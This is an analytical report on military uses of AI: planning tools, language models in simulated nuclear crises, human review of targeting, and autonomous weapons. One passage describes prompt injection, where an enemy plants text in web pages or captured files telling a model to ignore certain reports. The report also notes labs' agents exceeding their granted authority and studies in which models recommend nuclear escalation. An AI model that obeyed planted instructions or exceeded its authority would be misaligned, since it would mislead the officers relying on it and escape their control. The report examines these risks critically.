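The official account of the second experiment is more favourable than the general's description of it. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the machine's performance as "on par" with the crews', but Major General Robert Claude told reporters that its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, it proposed an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day. Both descriptions can be right, since the crews made mistakes too. But an error like that is hard to spot, because the plan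 looks sensible until someone checks the forecast.

The number of options makes them harder to check. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Henley mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time and would have been valid more than 90% of the time after a single adjustment. If 70% of 300 options are valid, 90 are bad, and even at 97%, nine are bad. No staff would read all 300, so it would be more useful to know how often the top option is wrong, but the Air Force hasn't published that figure.

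The gap between 97% and 48% in the third experiment is the most striking result, and Henley presents it as a dramatic improvement in quality in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, was more careful in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). He said the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and given them an hour. Participants also received a briefing of about 20 pages and worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. One participant with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare.

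The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The 97% is the best tool's score, but it is compared with the typical performance of people, and neither account gives the other tools' scores. A fairer test would compare experienced planners using familiar data with a tool chosen in advance.

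The result is still relevant because staff in a real war also face unfamiliar problems under pressure. Ohlund observed that people forgot what they had just read while the best tools retained it, which is a good reason to want such tools. But he added that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Drafting courses of action is also just one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for producing a plan that units can carry out. The accounts don't identify which tools used language models, so the DASH results apply to AI planning software more broadly.

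Evidence about agents built on language models is thinner. Thunderforge, a Pentagon programme for the Pacific and European commands, uses agents from the company Scale AI. Writing on the company's behalf in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) say that formal plans can take two years and that agents will run thousands of simulations overnight to test alternatives. *Media Monitor* (2026) repeats a claim that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. It does not name the tester, and the claim appears alongside a promotion for a Scale AI handbook. A 36% gain is at least more believable for a whole planning team than the 400-fold speed-up that reporters calculated from DASH 2, because people still have to read, argue and agree.

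A usable plan can also be unwise. *WARBENCH* (2026) criticises tests of military language models for mainly scoring tactical success, and warns that a model optimised for enemy casualties or captured ground could repeat the errors of attrition warfare. In May the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told a House subcommittee that the question was no longer whether AI-enabled warfare works but how to extend it to more than three million users. Public tests of plan quality don't yet support his confidence that it works.

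### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested the advice that language models give when a crisis could turn into a war. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run eight invented countries and scored their escalation over time. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases arms races led to the use of nuclear weapons.

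*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts on overall strategy but differed on particular actions. They could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario altered their answers. The models tested are now several generations old.

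In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

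At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

Full nuclear war was much rarer, occurring only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had selected a lower step, but an accident rule that occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one raised it to full nuclear war. GPT-5.2 also lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline, in which it escalated far more. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the games can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

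The prompts also explain some of the behaviour. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable, so Gemini's "madman" style in that role partly followed its instructions. Another prompt told the player that the opportunity might not come again, which would encourage it to press the attack.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reduced the crisis to a single decision, with a model advising a country that alone had nuclear weapons, faced no retaliation and wanted to win. Nine models answered 30 times for each combination of language and situation. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the rate to 93%, while adding one to reason in Japanese gave a rate of 37%.

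In the largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), researchers from CSIS and Scale AI put multiple-choice questions to eight models. They used 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these recommendations were for threats.

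| Study | What the models did | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Played rival leaders over many turns | In 95% of games |
| Touchent | Made one decision, with no retaliation possible | From 0% to 100% of runs, depending on model and prompt |
| Jensen and colleagues | Chose among five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers for every model |

Part of the gap between 95% and 2% arises because the first figure is a share of games and the second is a share of answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players each making a choice every turn. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it.

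That can't explain the difference between the other two studies, since both counted single decisions. Both tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. These models launched in 53% to 100% of runs with Touchent's English prompts, but chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time on the questions from Jensen and colleagues. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win, ruled out retaliation and did not mention civilians. Jensen's team based its scenarios on research into real crises. A model's launch rate is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt.

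These studies do not directly estimate what a model would recommend in a real crisis. The lack of real stakes is a weaker objection for language models than for human players, who know they are playing a game. A model receives text in either case, so the studies' relevance depends on how closely that text resembles what a staff would type. Touchent presented the decision as a board game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A staff tool tuned for military use might refuse less often than a public chatbot, or be more cautious in other ways.

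The lack of human comparison is harder to overcome. Of the studies here, only Lamparth's put experts through the same crisis as the models. Nobody knows whether experienced officials would have chosen nuclear threats in 5% or 30% of Jensen's scenarios, or made more concessions in Payne's games. None of the newer studies measured whether a model's advice changed a person's decision, which is the effect that matters most for a decision-support system.

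### How the advice can fail

Language models sometimes produce false statements that read like true ones. In a planning system, a model could list a unit that doesn't exist or give a range that no missile has. Ohlund's team saw no invented facts in DASH 3, but the tools there worked from a short set of checked documents, and a wartime database is larger and messier. A model can also mislead planners by accurately summarising an outdated record, as could have happened with the entry for the school at Minab.

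Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues that some errors are unavoidable in language models. As Washington Technology explains his argument, a model performs a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word), so its answer can't be reliable if a task requires more computation than the available tokens allow. This is a good reason not to let a model calculate a refuelling schedule by itself. The objection is weaker for an agent that hands the schedule to a planning program, provided that the agent recognises when to do so and enters the right data.

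Language models can also change their answers when nothing important in the question changes. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers matched on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows considerable randomness, so a military system could be made more consistent. But consistency wouldn't make the advice good, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

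A model's tendency to agree with its user is harder to detect than inconsistency, which an officer may notice by asking the same question twice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had made the model too agreeable. If an officer asks for evidence that a vehicle is a launcher, a model with this tendency may collect the reports that support that view and play down the one suggesting a timber lorry. DASH and the crisis studies didn't test for this directly. Jensen's team came closest by adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. The additions increased nuclear recommendations significantly for three of the eight models, by up to eight percentage points.

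An enemy could manipulate a language model by planting instructions in text it will read, such as a sentence in a web page or captured file telling it to ignore certain reports. This can work because an officer's instructions and the documents that the software retrieves reach the model in the same form, and developers have no fully reliable way to make it treat the documents only as information. Tools that read news feeds and other public sources are the most exposed. Developers can limit the damage by restricting what the model can do after reading such material, and by showing users the original passage behind each claim.

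Those restrictions matter more for agents than for chatbots, which only produce text. A misled agent with the right permissions could send a drone to the wrong place. In 2026 several AI laboratories reported that their own agents had exceeded the authority they were given. A Pentagon intelligence-security official told Washington Technology that many defence offices were starting to deploy agents and that staff could build their own. The official was enthusiastic about the opportunities but expected governing all the agents to be nearly impossible.

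## Human review of machine recommendations

Armed forces usually answer worries about faulty recommendations by pointing out that a person has to approve each strike. The protection this gives depends on how well that person can check the recommendation.

### What the reviewer has to go on

Suppose software recommends attacking a vehicle it has identified as a missile launcher. The officer reviewing the recommendation sees an image with a box around a long vehicle, the label "launcher", a score of 0.9 and a report of a radio burst nearby. She doesn't see the vehicles that scored just below the threshold, or how often identifications with a score of 0.9 have been wrong in woodland. If a language model summarised the evidence for her, it may have left out an analyst's remark that the vehicle could be civilian.

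Kane and Chaudhry worry that operators will defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. Coordinates accurate to a metre show how well the system has located a vehicle, but not whether the vehicle is a launcher.

The time available for review varies greatly. An officer may have two minutes if the target is a launcher about to fire, whereas planners can spend weeks on a barracks. Few figures on review times are public, and those are disputed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to review Lavender's suggestions are probably wrong.

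Refusing a recommendation is also risky for the officer. If she approves a bad target, she can point to the software and the data, but if she refuses and the launcher then fires at a city, she alone must answer for the refusal. People tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, and this gives her some reason to refuse. But pressure from a commander who wants more strikes by evening can easily outweigh it.

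### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, for example by approving an attack on a timber lorry. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Before the strike on the school at Minab, some staff reportedly assumed that Maven would flag old intelligence, which would be an error of omission.

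The opposite is algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. An officer who has seen ten false alarms in a row may dismiss the next alert even though it correctly identifies a launcher.

Approving a wrong recommendation doesn't prove automation bias. If a system is right 97% of the time and the officer has no evidence against a particular recommendation, accepting it may be reasonable. To identify automation bias, researchers therefore need cases in which people could have checked the recommendation.

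### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft and some of its features were hidden.

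In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been "extensively" tested or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

People switched their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

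This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it sounds, because participants who switched from a wrong answer to a right one counted the same as those the machine misled. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice. The well-tested human analyst persuaded them more often than any other adviser did.

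In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of those rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds where it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and views and knowledge of AI. These figures leave out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and had it confirmed, so they don't give the share of errors that reviewers would miss.

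The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality and little to whether it was a person or a machine, which is roughly what an army would want. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing.

The cadets' better performance is harder to explain. They took the test three years after the public, volunteered for it, and scored 77% in practice, compared with the public's 52%. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but it can't remove every difference between the groups. The researchers think military education may be responsible but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

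They also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds for both groups, but they counted any failure to switch after correct AI advice as aversion. Their table includes about as many rounds as one would expect if it covered all easy rounds with AI advice, so the 45% seems to include many rounds in which people were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

Review could be worse in actual targeting than in the experiment. The experiment's advice was wrong about half the time, whereas a useful detector is right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Participants also had to answer before seeing the advice, while a Maven user sees the label on the image. On the other hand, analysts reviewing a fixed site should have much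 longer than ten seconds, and they know that lives depend on the answer.

### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless a person stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an Army psychologist. He recounts that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. The Army originally advised against using automatic mode. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on that mode, while cutting training and using less experienced crews.

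Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot air-defence system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its operators believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen in the jet. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have signalled that it was friendly, had also failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the British inquiry also blamed Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, its firing doctrine and its crews' training.

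Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired. Some days later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only meant for the batteries to prepare. But they were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F-18 instead, and the pilot died.

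In the Tornado shootdown, automation misidentified the aircraft and people acted on the error. In the F-18 shootdown, it also turned an order to get ready into a launch. The order was meant as a precaution, but the officer didn't know, or had forgotten, that the system would fire when the launchers came off standby.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war, or two of the 11 that Hawley counts. Two cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they led the Army to look for causes beyond the two crews. SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory panel concluded Patriot had been given too much autonomy. An Army briefing reported by Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of everything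 else in the air.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay alert that long and then step in correctly. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer in the F-18 case because he hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley disagreed because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

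### The Vincennes, 1988

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job on ships and can also fire without human input. But the Navy trained several sailors to identify each aircraft themselves and to expect the equipment to fail. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft. But the crew reported a military aircraft descending as if to attack. The crew was fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of an assault that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

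The later West Point paper presents the Vincennes incident as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected what the system showed. The 2024 paper more cautiously describes a crew that did not seem to recognise the information. The difference matters for prevention, because more trust in Aegis would have helped a crew that saw the correct altitude and disbelieved it, but a crew that misread the display needed a clearer one, or someone whose only job was to read it.

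The identification rules could also make people more likely to fire. Under a 1991 Navy training manual, crews had to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and it did not give the correct friendly signal. The Tornado shows that this assumption can be dangerous, because its crew thought their identification equipment was working.

### The arithmetic of review

Both air-defence cases involved a handful of decisions. Target lists can contain thousands, so a small weakness in review can do a lot of damage. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that a force strikes every nomination its reviewers approve. Then:

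wrong strikes = nominations × error rate × share of errors that review misses

An older system makes 100 nominations a day, of which 20% are wrong. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors, which leaves 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 wrong strikes a day. A newer system has half the error rate but makes 1,000 nominations a day, and its hurried reviewers catch only 50% of the errors, which leaves 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50 wrong strikes a day.

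| Illustration | Nominations a day | Error rate | Errors caught | Wrong strikes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| Newer system, more volume, weaker review | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| Newer system, more volume, same review | 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| Newer system, same volume, weaker review | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Newer system, same volume, same review | 100 | 10% | 80% | 2 |

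The more accurate system causes over 12 times as many wrong strikes, mostly because it makes more nominations. Even at 100 nominations a day, it would cause five wrong strikes instead of four, because review is weaker. If review also stayed as good as before, the newer system would halve the number of wrong strikes. At 1,000 nominations a day, reviewers would have to catch 96% of the errors to keep wrong strikes to the original four.

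Review is likely to change as the number of nominations rises, because reviewers have less time for each one. Ten reviewers working eight-hour days have 48 minutes per nomination at 100 nominations a day, and less than five minutes at 1,000. The formula also leaves out correct nominations that reviewers reject. A reviewer who rejected every nomination would cause no wrong strikes, but would not prevent any launcher from firing.

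### Ways to strengthen review

A minimum review time is easy to write into an order, and it would stop an officer from rapidly approving a list of recommendations. The rule would need an exception for attacks already under way, which commanders could interpret too broadly. Extra time also would not correct bad evidence. For example, another ten minutes with the same outdated record would not have revealed the school at Minab.

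Independent evidence addresses that problem directly. One reviewer could examine a recent image without the machine's label and write down what it shows before seeing the recommendation. A second could work from different sources. The West Point paper cites a research review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Simply adding an explanation may increase misplaced trust if the explanation is simplistic. Independent evidence is probably the most useful remedy, though gathering it takes staff and time, and recent images aren't always available.

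Planting errors among the recommendations would show whether reviewers catch them. Airport security services already insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners. A targeting cell could do the same with false nominations, provided that the software reliably removed them before they could reach a weapon. If reviewers caught 40 out of 50, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. However, reviewers who catch crude decoys might still miss a subtle database error.

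The West Point results give some support for training, and experience with Patriot shows what that training has to include. Hawley wants operators to practise on difficult cases in which the system is wrong, instead of drilling a fixed procedure. After 2003 the Army added scenarios like the two shootdowns and taught crews to question Patriot's classifications. But it didn't make training much longer, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. A short course could even do harm if Horowitz and Kahn are right that a little knowledge of AI increases reliance on it.

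A limit on volume has the most predictable effect. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, ten reviewers can handle 240 nominations in an eight-hour day. The force could add reviewers or leave the rest until the next day, though some targets would escape. For missile defence, a limit makes little sense, because the enemy decides how many missiles arrive. Hawley accepts that people can't approve each shot against a large salvo, and that operators who trust the automation too little can also fail. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence. This largely removed them from the war, but luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

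*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and proposes certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. The Patriot missile system supports this view, since its automatic mode gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement. Commanders tried to add such a point by putting the launchers on standby.

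### Review was hurried before AI too

Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that critics compare them with a careful human review that often didn't happen. The crew of the Vincennes had only minutes to act, and analysts with printouts and separate terminals also approved bad targets. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue against closely managing each machine action. They would have commanders state their intent, set limits and accept a level of risk, as they do with human subordinates. This works only if the subordinate understands the intent, and in the F-18 case the system fired when the officer intended only to prepare.

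The claim that automation frees time for judgement is stronger. If the ten reviewers in the earlier example spent 97% of their time gathering data, as Drew Cukor said people did before Maven, they would have less than a minute and a half of each 48-minute review for analysis. If software did all the gathering, they would have nearly five minutes, more than three times as long, even at 1,000 nominations a day.

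But Cukor was describing the work in general, and time spent gathering data can be useful. An analyst looking for a photograph may notice a new wall or a football pitch. The gain also disappears if the force responds to it by cutting staff, since with two reviewers instead of ten, each nomination would get 58 seconds.

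## Weapons that select and attack targets themselves

Whoever launches an autonomous weapon system approves a type of target, a place and a period of time. The system's software then selects and attacks individual targets within those limits, without a person reviewing each one.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose jamming prevents a commander from flying a piloted drone into a valley where a missile launcher is hidden. The commander instead sends an armed drone that can search by itself. Before takeoff, the crew load its limits: a 10 km by 10 km square, a maximum of two hours, and two villages where it must not attack. They also load a target profile, a stored description that the software will compare with sensor data. Then they activate the weapon, which cannot attack until it enters the square.

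The drone flies up and down the square in lanes. At 100 km/h, with a camera that covers a strip 500 metres wide, it needs the full two hours to search the area. In that time a lorry travelling at 60 km/h could arrive from 120 km away, so the commander's knowledge of who is in the valley becomes less reliable as the search goes on. That is a good reason to keep the area small and the time short.

A target profile can be as simple as a radio frequency, but for a camera drone it is usually an image-recognition model. Before attacking, the software might require a score above 0.9 in 20 successive frames, a position inside the square and outside the villages, and enough time left. If all these conditions hold, the drone dives at the vehicle. The software does not weigh the value of the launcher against the danger to a family parked beside it, though the designers may have added a substitute, such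 as a rule against attacking near people. The commander has to make that judgement before launch, without knowing what the scene will look like.

The crew can order the drone to break off if the radio link works. Without a link, the software can abort if the score drops during the dive or the vehicle leaves the square. A dive from 500 metres at 50 metres a second lasts ten seconds, and at some point before impact it is too late to steer away. A drone that finds nothing may fly home or destroy itself. After an attack without a link, the commander may not know what the drone hit until another drone photographs the site.

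A weapon that selects its own targets can attack the false alarms that an analyst using Maven could reject. The launcher detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged 2% of other vehicles. If a drone with that detector passed 50 other vehicles before it reached a launcher, the probability that it would attack one of them is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 64%, assuming independent errors. With five vehicles, the probability is about 10%. A commander can therefore reduce the risk without improving the detector by choosing a search area with fewer other vehicles.

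### How much each type leaves to the machine

Ships and bases have had automatic defences such as Aegis and Patriot since at least the 1980s, to counter attacks that come too fast or from too many directions for people to respond. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that armed forces have not used these systems' automatic modes widely in war.

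A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The classic example is the Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1980s. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints an article explaining how it works. Troops launch the Harpy from the ground, and for up to nine hours it scans for air-defence radars and dives onto any it detects. The long flight matters because crews often switch their radars off to hide.

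A radar signal makes a fairly safe target profile. The analyst Zak Kallenborn points out in the same article that recognition software might mistake a child walking down the street for a soldier, but the child won't have a powerful radar in a backpack. But the signal doesn't show who is standing next to the radar.

Other loitering munitions have a pilot for almost the whole flight. According to Just Security, operators of earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 gave up control only at the final dive, when the weapon could pursue the chosen target without a link to the operator. Ukraine used a similar arrangement in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the targets on their screens, and the drones could correct their course after losing the signal. Just Security says the onboard software could also identify and prioritise targets.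 If the software ever changed which aircraft a drone hit, that attack was close to autonomous.

Interceptors destroy other aircraft in flight. Typically, a person selects an incoming drone on a radar screen and assigns an interceptor to it, and a sensor in the interceptor's nose guides it over the last stretch. There are fewer objects in the air to mistake for the target than there are on a road, but an interceptor can still hit a friendly aircraft, as the Patriot system did.

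Swarms would leave the most decisions to software. Scharre distinguishes 10,000 drones that each look for a target from 10,000 that cooperate, for example by attacking from several directions at once or repairing a broken communications network. In a cooperating swarm, software also decides which drone attacks what, and when. A single operator could not approve each attack. If 100 drones each sent one approval request a minute, the operator would have 0.6 seconds for each.

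| Type | What a person usually settles | What the software settles |
|---|---|---|
| Ship or base defence in automatic mode | When to switch it on, and the criteria for a threat | Which incoming objects to shoot at, and when |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Area, time and type of radar | Which radar to attack, and when |
| Drone that finishes an attack without a link | The particular target | How to follow and hit it |
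| Interceptor | Usually the particular aircraft | The final approach |
| Cooperative swarm | Mission, area and types of target | Targets, timing and the division of work |

In 2021 the Red Cross observed that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. That description fits a warship's missile defence well, but it fits poorly with a drone that uses a camera to look for soldiers along a road.

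### What is known of use in war

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has hunted people concerns Libya. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts described an offensive launched a year earlier by forces loyal to the government in Tripoli. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons were set up to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

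The panel did not say that any of them attacked without a link, or that one killed somebody by itself. Missiles and howitzers were also firing in that battle, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to one weapon. In the article that Rešlová reprints, Kallenborn says the panel's wording strongly implies that machine-learning software was used in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepts only that the drone could operate that way.

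The EurAsian Times reported that the chief executive of STM, the drone's maker, denied the claim and told reporters that an operator has to press a button. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official Demir called such an attack impossible under the army's procedures and complained of an attempt to create a false impression. Yet STM had advertised machine-learning software for use against vehicles and people. STM had a business interest in both its advertising and its denial, so neither is good evidence of what soldiers did in Libya.

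The Kargu-2 was in Libya, in breach of an arms embargo, but its use there in an autonomous mode remains unproven. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains why the question may never be settled. The panel gave few technical details, and people on the ground could not have told an autonomous drone from a piloted one by looking at it.

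Far more evidence comes from Ukraine, but most of it concerns piloted drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties. CSIS reports that a small attack drone still takes three to six people to operate, including a pilot and a commander who decides on the attack. Software that recognises targets or helps with navigation is already routine in Ukraine.

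The best candidate for an autonomous weapon in this war is Russia's V2U, a loitering munition deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and Just Security writes that it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. CSIS states in one passage that nobody has fielded a drone able to do all of this alone and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Wreckage can't easily resolve this, because finding a computer capable of choosing a target doesn't show that it chose the one the drone hit.

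Reports from other recent wars are even weaker evidence. In May 2025 Pakistan said it had shot down Israeli-made Harop munitions sent by India. The Harop is related to the Harpy, but it has a camera that lets an operator pick the target, so its use doesn't show that software picked the target. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, mentions drone swarms in conflicts around the Middle East and in Ukraine. But news reports often call any large group of drones a swarm, and Scharre said in October 2025 that the drones in Ukraine weren't really cooperating.

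Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no official statement that it hasn't. American projects that could produce one include Project Whiplash, which is developing armed autonomous jet skis.

### Why jamming pushes both sides towards autonomy

A remotely piloted drone sends video to its operator and receives commands by radio. Jammers disrupt those signals. Hills and the curve of the Earth also block them, often just as a drone drops low to attack. CSIS calls this dependence on radio signals the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share.

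Suppose a drone flying at 100 km/h loses its link 300 metres from a lorry that the operator has marked. Tracking software can hold the target for the 11 seconds or so the drone needs to reach it. The defenders then bring in a stronger jammer that cuts the link 5 km away. The flight now takes three minutes, and in that time the lorry can drive 2 km and disappear under trees. The drone is then useful only if it can find a target itself. Because each side is responding to the other's last move, they can end up with autonomous weapons even if neither wanted them.

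Saving labour is another reason to make drones more autonomous. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and both the Ukrainian and Russian armies would like one person to control several drones, rather than needing a team for each.

Armies can also counter jamming without autonomy. Both sides fly drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, which carries video and commands and can't be jammed by radio. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, but it lets a person control the drone until impact. The success of these drones shows that armies will use a simpler fix than autonomy where it works.

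### How these weapons fail

An armed drone can get worse at recognising targets in unfamiliar surroundings, as Maven's models did outside the desert. People can also behave in ways that developers never anticipated. In one American test, Marines turned somersaults or hid under a cardboard box to get past a robot trained to detect people. A human guard would have noticed the moving box. An armed drone with the robot's weakness might miss soldiers or attack civilians.

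An enemy can also cause failures on purpose by using decoys that imitate targets. A plywood launcher can fool a weapon that uses a camera, and a cheap transmitter can fool one that homes in on radars. If a decoy stands next to an apartment block, people inside may die even though the weapon followed its target profile exactly.

Spoofing, which feeds false information to a sensor, can defeat the limits a commander sets on a weapon. Suppose a drone relies on satellite navigation to stay within an assigned square in an empty valley. A transmitter that shifts the drone's apparent position by 3 km could lead it over a village while its software still places it in the valley. Designers can have the drone check its position by comparing the ground below with stored images, but that works less well over snow or water.

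The law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and better maps won't help a weapon recognise them. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) warns that image processing may not detect that a person is unconscious or has internal injuries. A camera might detect a dropped rifle, but an injured soldier may be unable to drop one.

The Lieber Institute article argues that commanders can avoid most of the difficulty of telling fighters from civilians by using such drones only where they expect no civilians. The argument is persuasive for civilians, but this restriction doesn't protect soldiers who surrender, because they do so on the battlefield. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut pleaded by gesture with the crew of a Ukrainian drone. The crew dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he surrendered. The pilots had to understand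 improvised gestures that no target profile would have contained. Recognising surrender matters much less for a weapon that attacks only radars or incoming missiles.

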